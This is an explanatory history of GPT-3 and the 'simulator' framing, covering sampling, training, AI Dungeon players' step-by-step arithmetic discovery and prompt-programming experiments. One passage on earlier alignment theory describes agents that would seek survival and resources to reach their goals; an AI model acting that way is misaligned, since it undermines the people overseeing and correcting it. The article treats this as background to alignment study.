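# How GPT-3 Came to Be Called a Simulator, 2019 to 2022

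## How GPT-3 writes text, and the kinds of AI it was compared with

GPT-3 is a language model, a computer program that continues whatever text a person gives it. OpenAI described it in a paper in May 2020 and opened it to selected outside users that June. It could produce a love letter, a tax memo or a quarrel between two wizards, depending on the opening lines. Some of its heaviest users came to feel that the existing words for AI systems did not fit it. In September 2022 one of them, writing under the name janus, proposed the word "simulator" for a system with no goals of its own that can produce many characters, each with its own aims and knowledge. To argue for the word, janus started from how GPT-3 generates text and contrasted it with older ideas of what an advanced AI might be, such as an agent, a tool, an oracle or a genie.

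### The generation loop

GPT-3 works on tokens, which are short pieces of text from a fixed list of about 50,000. A common word is usually one token, while a rare surname may be split into four or five. The sentence "The captain opened the door." is six tokens, one for each word and one for the full stop.

Suppose a user types the prompt "The captain opened the". The network, a very large mathematical function, takes those four tokens as input and returns the probability of each token in its vocabulary coming next. In a simplified example, it might give "door" 50%, "letter" 30% and "hatch" 20%, though in practice thousands of other tokens would share some of the probability. A separate routine then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, a step called sampling. If it draws "door", it adds "door" to the prompt and feeds all five tokens back into the network, which returns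 new probabilities, perhaps 40% for a full stop and 20% for "and". This repeats until the routine draws a token that marks the end of a text or the text reaches a length the user has set. The resulting text is called a rollout.

The loop never goes back to change a token. If the draw had given "letter", every later token would have depended on that word, and whatever stood behind the door would not have entered the story. The same prompt can therefore produce quite different stories on different runs.

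Users can adjust how random the draw is with a setting called temperature. The routine raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to one. At T = 1 the probabilities don't change. At T = 0.5 the chance of "door" rises from 50% to about 66%, and at T = 2 it falls to about 42%. As T approaches zero, the routine picks the most likely token nearly every time, which often makes the prose dull and repetitive.

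The network can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called the context window. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, gives the limit as 2,048 tokens, or roughly 1,500 English words. Generating text does not change the network, so only the text in the window carries over from one step to the next. In a long story the opening eventually drops out of the window, and a captain named there may later be given a different name unless the user puts the opening back.

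### Where the probabilities come from

The probabilities are the product of training on next-token prediction. During training the network receives passages that people wrote and gives, at each position, its probabilities for the token that follows. The training software looks up the probability p that the network gave to the token that really came next, and charges a penalty of −ln p, the log loss. If the passage reads "The captain opened the letter" and the network gave "letter" 30%, the penalty is 1.20. Had it given "letter" only 1%, the penalty would have been 4.61. The software then shifts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, a little in whatever direction lowers the average penalty over N tokens:

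L = −(1/N) Σ ln p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

The expected log loss is lowest when the network's probabilities match the real frequencies, a property that comes up often in arguments about GPT-3. Suppose that in a certain sort of text "door" follows 60% of the time and "letter" 40%. A network that gives exactly those probabilities has an average penalty of 0.67, while one that gives "door" 90% and "letter" 10% averages 0.98. The penalty depends only on the probability the network gave to the text that came next, not on whether that text is true or well written. The loop described above plays no part in this kind of training, because the text in the window always comes from the training data and never from the network's own output.

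Perplexity is a more readable form of the same measure, equal to e raised to the power of the average loss. A perplexity of 20 means the network was as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing among 20 equally likely words. On the Penn Tree Bank, an old test collection of English text, GPT-2 scored 35.8 and GPT-3 scored 20.5.

### GPT-2 and GPT-3

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. The model had 1.5 billion parameters and had learned from 8 million web pages that users of the discussion site Reddit had linked to and other users had approved. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) called the model "chameleon-like" because it took on the style and content of the prompt. The announcement also reported failures, such as descriptions of fires burning under water. About half the samples were reasonable on subjects common in the data, such as Brexit or *The Lord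 of the Rings*, but the model could do much worse on technical subjects.

OpenAI was worried about misuse, so it first released only a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters. It released larger versions in May and August 2019, then the full model in November, including its weights, the parameter values needed to run it. Hobbyists with good enough computers could then run the full model at home or train it further on text of their choice.

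GPT-3 had nearly the same design as GPT-2 but was more than a hundred times larger, with 175 billion parameters. It was trained on 300 billion tokens. About 60% of the training mix came from a filtered crawl of the web and 22% from pages linked from Reddit, with books and Wikipedia making up the rest. Brown and colleagues trained eight models of different sizes and found that the loss fell smoothly as they used more computing power for training.

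"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" is mostly about what the largest GPT-3 model could do when the prompt alone specified the task. A zero-shot prompt contains an instruction but no solved examples, while a few-shot prompt includes several solved examples. The results on LAMBADA, a test in which the model must supply the last word of a passage, show why the prompt matters. A plain language model cannot tell that the passage should end after one word, so it spreads its probability over longer continuations as well. With the same network and only the prompt changed, GPT-3 got 76.2% right zero-shot, 72.5% with one example in a fill-in-the-blank format, and 86.4% with several examples.

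Unlike GPT-2, GPT-3 was never available to download. People used it through an API, a service that took a prompt over the internet and sent back a continuation. OpenAI (2020) described this as "text in, text out" when it opened the service on 11 June 2020. The company gave three reasons for keeping the weights: it needed the revenue, few outsiders could afford to run so large a model, and it could cut off a customer who misused the service. The API began as a free two-month private beta, for which people had to apply, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020). By March 2021, more than 300 applications used GPT-3, and it produced an average of 4.5 billion words a day, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021). OpenAI (2021) ended the waiting list for developers in supported countries on 18 November 2021.

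### Base models and instruction-tuned models

Everything so far describes a base model, which has been trained only to predict the next token. People who know only ChatGPT and its successors have probably never used one, and its output can seem strange. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), which introduced the InstructGPT models, compared their output with GPT-3's on a prompt that asked for an explanation of the moon landing to a six-year-old. InstructGPT gave an explanation, while GPT-3 produced more requests of the same kind, such as to explain gravity, relativity or the big bang. This is a sensible continuation, since a page that contains one such request may well be a list of them.

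Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, explained how the new models differed. The researchers hired about 40 contractors to write example answers to prompts, then trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts. The contractors also ranked several outputs for each of some 33,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a second network to predict the rankings. Finally, they tuned the language model to produce outputs that the second network scored highly. The whole method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

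The contractors preferred InstructGPT's output to GPT-3's 85% of the time, or 71% of the time when GPT-3 was given a few-shot prompt. OpenAI said the tuning took less than 2% as much computing and data as the original training, and described it as unlocking abilities that GPT-3 already had but that were hard to bring out with prompts.

An early version of InstructGPT had been available on the API since January 2021, and on 27 January 2022 InstructGPT models, trained slightly differently from the published method, became the default. "GPT-3" in a text from 2022 may therefore mean either the base model or a tuned one. The descriptions of GPT-3 as a simulator are mainly about the base model, and whether they also apply to tuned models is a separate question.

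### Agents, tools, oracles and genies

The categories people tried to apply to GPT-3 were older than the model. They come from AI alignment, the study of how to get AI systems to do what people intend. The field took shape in the 2000s, when there were no powerful AI systems to examine.

Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, made the best-known case for tools. Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, was explaining why GiveWell would not recommend the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. One objection was that the institute assumed such an AI would be an agent. Karnofsky illustrated the difference between an agent and a tool with two short programs. Both first calculate which action would most increase some quantity, given the data available. The agent then carries out the action,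 while the tool displays the result, along with the likely consequences and the alternatives, and leaves the decision to a person. Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and traffic and shows the best one, leaving the driver free to ignore it. Nothing in such a program gives it a reason to mislead the driver, and Karnofsky thought an advanced AI of this kind would be far safer than an agent.

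The institute's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky was not persuaded that tool AI was a separate category. In *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012), he treated it as a special case of the oracle, a system built to answer questions truthfully. Karnofsky had anticipated this objection, arguing that the oracles in the institute's discussions were agents in confinement, or agents whose goal was to be helpful, whereas a tool was supposed to have no goal.

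Chapter 10 of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) sorts possible AI systems into four "castes": oracles, genies, sovereigns and tools. An oracle answers questions, so a pocket calculator is an oracle for arithmetic. A genie carries out a command and then waits for the next. A sovereign has an open-ended mandate to act in the world, which makes it the clearest example of an agent, a system that chooses actions to bring about a goal. Bostrom doubted that tools would stay tools, because software that searches cleverly enough for solutions may have to manage its own search, and would then start to resemble an agent.

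Scott Alexander later used the problem of global warming to illustrate three of the terms in his newsletter, Astral Codex Ten. An agent with the goal of stopping global warming works toward it without further instructions. A genie, on command, writes and sends an angry letter to the coal industry, then waits for the next command. An oracle, when asked how best to stop global warming, describes a plan but does not carry it out.

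Agents got most of the attention before 2020. They seemed dangerous because theorists argued that an agent with almost any goal would seek things that would help achieve it, such as survival and resources, a tendency known as instrumental convergence. Advanced AI also seemed likely to take the form of an agent, because many thought reinforcement learning would lead to general AI. This method trains a system by rewarding results, and it had produced successes such as the Go-playing program AlphaGo.

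Like Karnofsky, the engineer Eric Drexler dissented. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2019) summarised his case, in which he expected a collection of narrow services. Google Translate and AlphaGo were separate programs, and on this view there was no reason to write one that did both jobs. GPT-3, which arrived nine months later, did not fit this view well either. A single network could translate French, answer trivia questions and write news articles, though OpenAI had not built it specifically for any of these tasks.

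The pseudonymous author janus published "Simulators" on 2 September 2022 on LessWrong, a discussion site where much alignment research first appears. Janus wrote the essay while at Conjecture, an alignment company in London, and included passages that GPT-3 had generated from an early outline. Janus used "GPT" to mean any transformer (the type of network behind GPT-2 and GPT-3) trained by next-token prediction, and argued that none of the established categories of AI described it well.

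### Timeline

- **February 2019:** OpenAI announces GPT-2 and releases a small version.
- **November 2019:** OpenAI releases the full GPT-2.
- **December 2019:** Nick Walton releases AI Dungeon 2, a text adventure game that runs on GPT-2.
- **May–June 2020:** OpenAI publishes the GPT-3 paper and opens the API to selected users.
- **February 2021:** Laria Reynolds and Kyle McDonell publish a paper on prompt programming, the design of prompts to get a chosen behaviour from a model.
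- **November 2021:** OpenAI drops the waiting list for GPT-3.
- **January 2022:** InstructGPT becomes the default on the API.
- **2 September 2022:** janus publishes "Simulators".
- **30 November 2022:** OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- **December 2022:** Alignment researchers are still publishing their first responses to the essay.

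## AI Dungeon and what its players learned about GPT-3

While OpenAI limited the GPT-3 API to selected applicants, anyone could use a version of the model through a text adventure game called AI Dungeon. Nick Walton, a student at Brigham Young University, built the first version of the game at a hackathon in spring 2019 and moved it to GPT-3 in mid-2020. Players typed whatever they liked and the model continued the story. Some began using the game to study the model, and in July 2020 a few of them found that a character could solve sums that GPT-3 normally got wrong if the character worked through the steps aloud.

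### From GPT-2 to Dragon

In the 1970s, players of text adventures such as Colossal Cave Adventure and Zork steered the story with short commands like "Go west" (Publishers Weekly, *AI Storytelling Game May Expand Publishing's Horizons*, 2020). Those games could respond only to commands their programmers had planned for. Walton had been playing Dungeons & Dragons, in which a human dungeon master decides what happens after anything a player tries, and he wanted a program that could do the same. *2019: A.I. Dungeon*, from the history series 50 Years of Text Games, describes how he went about it.

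The first version of AI Dungeon, released on 15 April 2019, used the smallest GPT-2 model to write both the story and a menu of actions for the player. At each choice, the program gave the model the opening prompt, the last block of story and the last action, but left out everything in between, according to Boing Boing's *AI Dungeon offers infinite, baffling adventures created with GPT-2* (2019).

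AI Dungeon 2 followed on 5 December 2019, a month after OpenAI released the full GPT-2. Walton replaced the menu with a box in which players could type anything. He also fine-tuned the model, continuing its training on a smaller, specialised collection of text. *Here Be Dragons*, an item in a DeepLearning.AI newsletter, reports that the collection was 30 megabytes of text from a site for choose-your-own-adventure stories. The stories address the reader as "you". In the training file, each action stood on its own line after a ">" sign, followed by a passage describing the result, so the model learned this format as well as the genre.

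Each new session of the game copied five gigabytes of model data between servers, which cost 30 or 40 cents. The bill reached $50,000 in three days, so Walton took the game offline, and within days fans were sharing the model among themselves. The game had 100,000 players after a week and more than a million by February 2020. Walton and his brother Alan founded a company, Latitude, to run it.

In mid-2020 Latitude gave paying players a model called Dragon. In *AI Dungeon: Dragon Model Upgrade*, Walton wrote that it was based on GPT-3 and that Latitude had spent several weeks with OpenAI testing it and fine-tuning it on AI Dungeon data. Dragon was therefore not quite the base model that Brown and colleagues had described, but many people who posted its output did not know this or did not mention it.

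### One turn of the game

Players began each turn by entering an action ("Do"), a line of speech ("Say") or a piece of narration ("Story"). *2019: A.I. Dungeon* prints a session in which the player is Ragnar, a wizard who has come to a ruin to find a magical book. After Ragnar opened a volume in a language no human could understand, the player chose "Story" and wrote that Ragnar's mind began to vibrate with an alien frequency. If the player had chosen "Do" and typed "see if I can fly", the program would have turned it into "> You see if you can fly."

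The program then assembled a prompt. In the 2020 versions, this could include facts the player had pinned, such as that Ragnar is looking for the book of essence, which went into every prompt however long the story became. Players could also write World Info, notes that the program added when a certain keyword came up. The recent history came next, at one stage the last eight exchanges between player and model, followed by the new input. The program kept no separate record of Ragnar's health, possessions or whereabouts, so if the prompt did not mention the staff he had been carrying, the model had no other record of it.

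The network continued this text one token at a time, and the program showed the player the result. The first continuation left Ragnar weak and tired. The player pressed the retry button, which sampled a new continuation of the same prompt, and Ragnar felt stronger and more energetic than ever before. The player kept the second version. Two lines later Ragnar tried to fly, fell, tried again and succeeded.

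Players could also undo a turn or rewrite the model's text, and the rewritten passage became part of the next prompt. Apart from the ">" in front of actions, the prompt did not show which sentences the player had written or whether any had been revised. If the model wrote that a knight ran away and the player changed this to "he stands his ground", the model would continue from the changed version. Much of a character's personality could therefore come from the player, and a reader of the finished transcript could not tell how much.

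### Why people used it to study GPT-3

AI Dungeon appealed to players partly because it let them use GPT-3 without writing any code. In *The holy founding text of The Church of the Next Word* (2020), a discussion on MetaFilter, a commenter advised anyone who wanted to try GPT-3 to use the game's premium version, which cost $10 a month, with the first week free.

The game also allowed tests that benchmarks did not. The questions in the GPT-3 paper mostly called for one answer, which the researchers scored. A player could react to an answer, explain what was wrong with it and ask again, over hundreds of turns. Players could also choose settings other than a dungeon, since the fine-tuned model could still imitate most of what GPT-2 or GPT-3 had learned from the web. A player who wrote the opening of an interview with Mahatma Gandhi would get answers roughly in his manner, with some facts about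 his life. Players could ask a character for its reasons, then undo the question and reword it, as a crude experiment that changed one thing at a time.

*GPT-3, etc*, a July 2020 post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, proposed a rough criterion for general intelligence. A system should pass the Turing test, by conversing well enough to be taken for a person, and should also solve general problems. The post judged that the AI Dungeon examples achieved preliminary versions of both.

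### Characters, casts and aims

The early versions could drop all their characters within a turn or two. In a session with the April 2019 game, the player enters a dungeon to find the necromancer who killed their family and meets a giant with a longsword. The player picks an option about a passage full of ghouls. In the next block, the giant has vanished, the player has joined the ghouls, and the narration addresses someone called Meg, who has not appeared before. The necromancer does not come up again. Janelle Shane's AI Weirdness post on the first GPT-2 dungeon games, *Dungeon crawling or lucid dreaming* (2019), is aptly titled, because people in dreams also turn into other people without anyone remarking on it. AI Dungeon 2 was better, though the trade site Game Developer found that it still lost track of situations over several turns.

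Characters could give up their aims just as easily. In the Straight Dope message board thread *AI Dungeon - the infinite storytelling generator*, a player described being a knight sent to fight a dragon. The player offered the dragon "a lucrative career in sales", and it accepted and flew away. At the home office, a surprised saleswoman agreed to prepare a new employee packet for the dragon and remarked that it was very good at its job.

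The dragon arguably did have an aim, but its hostility came from the text so far, and the job offer changed what kind of text it was. A dragon that would fight the knight in a heroic fantasy may well take the job in a comic sketch. The fine-tuning probably helped too, since the game's training stories centre on the reader's choices, and such stories are dull if clever ideas never work. The same network wrote the dragon and the saleswoman, and it had no stake in either outcome.

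With Dragon, characters kept to their purposes better. In one session from 2020, the player knocks at a locked door and asks for the book of essence. A voice asks suspiciously what the player wants it for. The player claims to be a humble seeker of knowledge, and the voice replies that it guards the library and that the only way to the book is past it. The player must beat it at chess before trying to take the book. After three exchanges the guard is still guarding the library, and nobody had suggested the chess match to it, though three exchanges fit easily into the prompt. Walton reported a Dragon story that held together for hundreds of actions, but admitted that he particularly liked that sample and that it might be "slightly cherry picked".

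Shane made the most direct comparison. In July 2020 she repeated her December 2019 test involving a goose and found the new story far more coherent, as Publishers Weekly reported. Between the two tests, Latitude had also added pinned facts and longer histories to the prompt, so some of the improvement may have come from the game rather than the new model.

### Arithmetic in dialogue

The players' most important discovery was a way to improve GPT-3's arithmetic. The model failed at most multiplication when a prompt only asked for the answer. In July 2020, users of AI Dungeon and the API found that it did much better if they set up a conversation with a character and had the character solve the problem step by step. The writer Gwern Branwen, who collected early experiments with GPT-3, gives this account in *NN Inner Monologue* (2021).

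The original posts are scattered, but Gwern's *‘inner monologue (AI)’ directory* lists several. Some are from threads about AI Dungeon on the video games board of 4chan, an anonymous forum. In one, players questioned Holo, a wise wolf from a Japanese novel series. In another, Lilly, a character from the visual novel *Katawa Shoujo*, did the arithmetic. The directory also lists two posts of 17 July 2020 by a user called kleptid.

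Gwern's explanation of why this worked is that one mistake spoils everything after it, so a small gain in accuracy on each step can greatly improve the final answer. If a problem takes five steps and the model gets each one right 90% of the time, it will get all five right only about 59% of the time (0.9⁵). If writing the steps out makes each one easier and raises the figure to 99%, the whole answer will be right about 95% of the time. By Gwern's estimate, a similar gain from a larger model alone might require one more than ten times the size.

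The other part is memory. The network does a fixed amount of calculation for each token, so it has very little room for working if it must give the product of 34 and 27 at once. A character who talks through the problem can first write that 34 × 20 is 680, then that 34 × 7 is 238. Both numbers are now in the text, where the network can use them, and it only has to add them to get 918. People on the web seldom write out their working, so the most likely text after a bare arithmetic problem is usually just an answer. The working is more likely to appear in a scene where a patient tutor explains the method to a pupil.

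Zachary Robertson's *You Can Probably Amplify GPT3 Directly* (2020) describes a more ambitious attempt, in which Robertson tried to get GPT-3 to add up a list of numbers by recursion, treating the sum of a list as its first item plus the sum of the rest. Robertson first asked, inside AI Dungeon, how to do this in two steps. The model explained the first step badly, then recovered after further prompting. Robertson then opened two separate sessions, one to return the first item in the list and the other to keep a running total. The model made mistakes with large additions, but a full run succeeded with two retries, both for replies that were not answers.

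Robertson said where the retries occurred, which few players did, but a person was still carrying the results between sessions and deciding when the job was finished. One commenter worried that the most widely shared GPT-3 examples would be those in which the human's work was hardest to see, but thought there was only a little of that here. Another reader pasted in Robertson's opening question with Dragon switched on and got a useless reply recommending a function called "recursive_sum()". Robertson answered that the reader had given up too soon and that the method was to keep explaining until the model caught on.

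The arithmetic finding has held up well. Researchers later arrived at the same idea under the names "scratchpad" and "chain-of-thought", and by 2023 it was standard to train models on step-by-step text that other models had written. The headline of Reisner's April 2026 article in The Atlantic, *How 4chan Gamers Accidentally Invented AI Reasoning*, slightly overstates the players' role. Gwern credits API users as well as AI Dungeon players, and the directory includes a 2017 paper by Ling and colleagues on teaching a program to solve algebra problems and explain the solutions. The players found that a general model, with no training for the purpose, would reason better if the story called for it. Latitude soon used the idea. Its article *How We Accidentally Gave our Bots Their Personalities* (2021) described bots that wrote an intermediate remark about a text before scoring it, and that seemed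 to acquire personalities in the process.

The discovery made it harder to say what GPT-3 was. A wrong answer from one character did not show that the network was incapable of the right one, because another scene might produce it. People soon disagreed about whether to blame GPT-3's mistakes on the model or on the character.

### What the transcripts are worth as evidence

On 2 August 2020 Walton warned on Twitter that his game, AI Dungeon, was "a poor test of GPT-3's abilities in general" (nickwalton00, 2020). He disclosed that GPT-2 generated the first continuation of any custom prompt. Latitude had arranged this to stop people from using the game as a back door to OpenAI's API. The game used GPT-3 from the second continuation onward.

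Under the safeguard, someone who opened a custom game, typed in a hard question, read the reply and left had tested GPT-2. The reader who failed to reproduce Robertson's result had done almost exactly this. If the safeguard was already in place, the useless reply about "recursive_sum()" is not evidence about GPT-3, but by the same reasoning Robertson's own first reply may also have come from GPT-2.

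Walton listed other differences in the same exchange. Latitude had fine-tuned the model on text adventures, blocked certain tokens, trimmed unfinished sentences from the output, and used only about the last 1,000 tokens of context, roughly half of GPT-3's window. A character in AI Dungeon might therefore forget a detail that would still have been in the prompt on the API. Players could not see the finished prompt or most of these settings.

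Sampling settings alone can change a story considerably. The 2019 game's weights still circulate, and lukasstraub2, in *AI Dungeon 2 model*, recommends running them at a temperature of 0.4 with a "top-p" of 0.9. This top-p setting keeps only as many of the most likely tokens as are needed to reach 90% of the probability. In the earlier example of the captain, the low temperature raises "door" from 50% to about 72% and cuts "hatch" from 20% to 7%. "Door" and "letter" together now pass 90%, so top-p sampling drops "hatch". A player would never see that word there, even though the network gave it a 20% chance, and might conclude that the model could not produce it.

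Dragon also changed from one month to the next. A Reddit user called PurdSurv, who had started playing a week earlier, complained that the game's writing had suddenly gotten worse. Latitude confirmed the problem in its patch notes and attributed it to a change on OpenAI's side. Other users said they were using GPT-3 when they had not selected the right model in the menu.

The players' own choices are harder to correct for. If one continuation in ten is good, a player willing to try 20 times has an 88% chance of getting at least one good one (1 − 0.9²⁰). *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?*, a post on LessWrong, described this as only the first of several filters. Players also trimmed text they did not want, shared the sessions that amused them, and passed on the best of what others had shared. A commenter replied that critics, in turn, liked to share failures, and that a bad prompt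 or a temperature of zero could hide an ability completely. Another commenter had started recording each retry, describing the range of outputs around any impressive result, and including failed runs. AI Dungeon made this difficult because it saved only one version of a story. A former player later built Loom, a writing program that keeps every version.

These problems weaken the evidence about characters and their aims much more than the evidence about arithmetic. A blind guess at a three-digit product has about one chance in 900 of being right, so ten such guesses would include the right answer roughly 1% of the time. A model that already had the first and last digits right would need far fewer tries, and a player could reveal the answer with a hint, but researchers have since reproduced the effect with fixed prompts and no retries. By contrast, a dragon can reasonably respond to a job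 offer in many ways, and players kept the responses they enjoyed. The transcripts show that one model could produce characters with very different aims, but they are a poor guide to how often a character would have kept its aim if the player had left the text alone.

In April 2021, Latitude introduced a filter after OpenAI found that some players were generating sexual stories about children. *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (Simonite, 2021) reported that players complained that the filter also flagged innocent phrases, such as "8-year-old laptop", and objected to Latitude's plan to have staff read flagged stories. For people who used the game to experiment, the filter was another hidden part of the system that could interrupt a session, and the prospect of staff reading their stories discouraged the long private sessions that had made the game useful. Gwern's page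 *GPT-3* continued to recommend Dragon's output, but specified that its example dated from before the game's "meltdown" of March 2021.

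## How a prompt tells the model who is writing

AI Dungeon players had found that GPT-3 did better at arithmetic when a character worked through the sums. Other people were getting similar effects on the API without characters, sometimes by changing one line at the top of the prompt. By early 2021 some of them had an explanation. GPT-3 had learned from text by a huge number of people, and a prompt is evidence about what kind of document this is and who wrote it. The network gives a high probability to whatever would come next in such a document, which may not be what the user wants.

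Gwern Branwen was already writing prompts on this principle in June 2020, and called the practice prompt programming. Gwern advised imagining that somebody had already written the desired text, and thinking how its first few sentences would go. To get a simple explanation of a difficult passage, a user could write that their second grader had asked what it meant. Text that begins this way probably continues in words a seven-year-old can follow.

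### One story with four introductions

In July 2020, Arram Sabeti, an early user of the API, ran a small test of how much one line of a prompt could change GPT-3's writing. In *GPT-3: Using Fiction to Demonstrate How Prompts Impact Output Quality* (2020), Sabeti made up a story title, "They Come From The Earth", and an author, John Vickersonik, and had GPT-3 write the beginning of the story under four introductions. The first called it an award-winning short story, and the second called it simply a short story. The third was "I wrote this short story plz enjoy:", and the fourth said the story came from fanfiction.net, a site where amateurs post their fiction. The rest of the prompt stayed the same.

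Sabeti generated five beginnings for each introduction and expected their quality to fall in that order, which he thought it did. In one of the "award-winning" stories, a crowd gathers to see a ship "like pilgrims at an altar". In one of the fanfiction.net stories, a girl called Katy finds black things moving in the dirt, and scientists come to her house to explain that the things are cockroaches. Sabeti also found more spelling and grammar mistakes in the fanfiction.net stories. GPT-3 could presumably still spell correctly, but mistakes are more common in that kind of document.

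The samples also share other features with their supposed sources. One "award-winning" story has its first sentence in capitals, as a magazine might print it. The narrator of one "plz enjoy" story insists that it is true and happened to "my family and I" in 1999. One fanfiction.net sample starts with a bracketed note about where somebody found the story.

Sabeti was the only judge and knew which introduction had produced each story, so the ranking is weak evidence. Some samples also don't fit it, such as a fanfiction.net story about a hungry hunter with a can of beans, which is arguably as good as most of those under the plain introduction. But Sabeti kept the first five stories for each introduction instead of choosing favourites, and left out only the four of 24 outputs that were not stories. These included a summary and a copyright notice, which a page introducing a short story might also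 contain.

### A mixture of writers

In *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, Reynolds and McDonell (2021) compared GPT-3 to a "superposition of authors". In physics, a system in superposition is in several states at once. A person continuing a text can produce only what that one person might write, but GPT-3's probabilities cover what anyone who could have written the prompt might write next.

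Ordinary probability theory gives a formula for this. If w stands for a possible writer, then

P(next | prompt) = Σ_w P(w | prompt) × P(next | w, prompt)

The first factor is the probability that w wrote the prompt, and the second is the probability that w would continue it in a given way. The formula multiplies the two for each writer and adds the results, so the probability of a continuation is an average over the writers, weighted by how likely each one is to have written the prompt.

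Suppose a prompt ends with a chemistry question, and that in text of this sort an expert writes the answer 10% of the time and a novice 90%. The expert gives the right answer with probability 0.95 and the novice with probability 0.3. A model that matched the text perfectly would be right with probability

0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.365

This is a poor result for a model that can reproduce an expert's answers. Now suppose the user adds a phrase that an expert is eight times as likely to write as a novice. The odds that the writer is an expert rise from 1:9 to 8:9, which is a probability of 8/17, or about 0.47. The chance of a right answer becomes

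0.47 × 0.95 + 0.53 × 0.3 ≈ 0.61

The phrase does not have to contain any chemistry, and the network has not changed. A second, independent phrase that favoured the expert just as strongly would raise the chance of a correct answer to about 0.87. More such phrases could never raise it above 0.95, because even the expert is sometimes wrong.

These figures assume a temperature of 1. Near zero, the model nearly always gives the most likely answer, so the result depends on how the novices go wrong. If their mistakes are all different, the right answer may still be the most likely one, at 36.5%. If they share one misconception, the resulting wrong answer is the most likely, at about 63%.

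The model's own output is also evidence about the writer, because it becomes part of the prompt. In the example, if the first answer after the added phrase is wrong, the probability that an expert is writing falls from 47% to about 6%. *Janus' GPT Wrangling*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, describes how GPT might mistakenly give a character in a Victorian story a cell phone. A human author would probably have had a reason to include the phone, so the story may turn into science fiction or a dream, with characters who discuss the inconsistencies in their world.

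All of this describes the model's behaviour. A network could produce the same probabilities without containing anything like a list of writers, and neither Sabeti nor Reynolds and McDonell looked inside GPT-3. The formula also leaves open what to call the model, and the alignment researcher Ryan Greenblatt later used the same distribution to argue against the word "simulator".

### Ruling out the wrong continuations

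If many different writers could have produced a prompt, some of them would continue it in ways the user did not intend. Reynolds and McDonell treated prompt programming largely as a matter of ruling out unwanted continuations. In one of their examples, the prompt reads "Translate French to English:" and then gives a French sentence. GPT-3 often continued with another French sentence, since nothing in the prompt showed that the French text was over. Adding a line break after the sentence or asking for a translation of "this French sentence" makes a translation more likely, but the passage could still go on in French. If the label "English:" comes after the sentence, almost any sensible continuation is a translation.

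Naming a well-known character in a prompt can rule out many responses at once. Instead of listing the criteria for a good answer to a moral question, a user could put the question to Mahatma Gandhi or Ayn Rand, whose opinions and assumptions might take paragraphs to describe. Reynolds and McDonell called this specifying a task by "memetic proxy", because it relies on ideas already familiar in the culture.

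A prompt can also indicate who is writing by setting up a familiar situation. Suppose someone wants GPT-3 to explain a subject thoroughly and simply, and to point out mistakes. Reynolds and McDonell warned that a prompt with just these instructions might lead to a comic dialogue in which the user is always wrong and the other speaker gets increasingly exasperated. They expected a conversation between a teacher and a student to be more reliable, because teachers already explain things and correct mistakes. They gave no figures for either version, but they did measure how different prompts affected translation.

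### Translation without examples

OpenAI had called its paper "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" because GPT-3's scores rose as the prompt included more solved examples. Reynolds and McDonell doubted that GPT-3 was learning much from them. Ten pairs of translated sentences cannot teach anyone French, so the model must already have known the language from its training. They proposed that the examples mainly helped the model identify which of its existing abilities to use, and they called this process "task location".

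If they were right, a clear prompt without examples should work about as well. Reynolds and McDonell could afford to test only one task, French-to-English translation, on Babbage and Curie, two of the smaller models on OpenAI's API. They scored the output with BLEU, which measures from 0 to 100 how closely a translation's words and phrases match those of a human translation. They first tried to reproduce OpenAI's results with OpenAI's prompts, then tested two new formats. The "simple colon" prompt was "French:" and the French sentence, with "English:" on the next line. The "master translator" prompt gave the French phrase, followed by "the masterful French translator flawlessly translates the phrase into English:".

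| Prompt | Solved examples | Babbage | Curie |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's format | 0 | 15.9 | 18.7 |
| OpenAI's format | 1 | 21.8 | 24.1 |
| OpenAI's format | 10 | 25.1 | 27.9 |
| Simple colon | 0 | 23.5 | 33.3 |
| Simple colon | 1 | 18.0 | 27.6 |
| Simple colon | 10 | 24.1 | 33.4 |
| Master translator | 0 | 26.5 | 32.9 |

On Curie, the simple colon prompt with no examples beat OpenAI's format with ten examples. On Babbage it did slightly worse, but the master translator prompt beat OpenAI's ten-example format on both models. Adding ten examples to the simple colon prompt made almost no difference, and adding one made it worse. Reynolds and McDonell looked at the output and found that GPT-3 sometimes treated the single example as part of a continuing story, so its subject matter leaked into the next translation. Ten unrelated sentences in a row are much less likely to look like a story.

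The results do not show that examples are useless, even for translation. OpenAI had reported a score of 38.3 for a model about the size Curie was thought to be, using 64 examples, higher than any score in the table. Reynolds and McDonell could not fit 64 examples through the API, and their scores for OpenAI's one-example prompt were well below OpenAI's own, perhaps because the API had changed. The master translator prompt did not clearly help. It scored three points more than the simple colon prompt on Babbage and slightly less on Curie, so most of the improvement on the larger model seems to have come from making the task clear, and little or none of it from describing the translator as a master.

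The failures are better evidence for task location than the average scores. With OpenAI's zero-shot prompt, GPT-3 often did not attempt a translation. It wrote another French sentence, or a row of underscores like the blank under a sentence on a student's worksheet. Such outputs score close to zero, so a model that scored 36 whenever it translated, but translated only half the time, would average about 18.

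In a follow-up post, janus tried to separate GPT-3's failures to attempt a translation from its inaccurate translations. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2021) reported in *larger language models may disappoint you* that the results seemed to support the suspicion that examples in a prompt weren't teaching GPT-3 to translate. Zero-shot prompts, which contain no examples, were less likely to get GPT-3 to attempt a translation, but the attempts were about as accurate as those with examples. On nostalgebraist's reading, the examples only showed "an already competent translator" that somebody wanted a translation.

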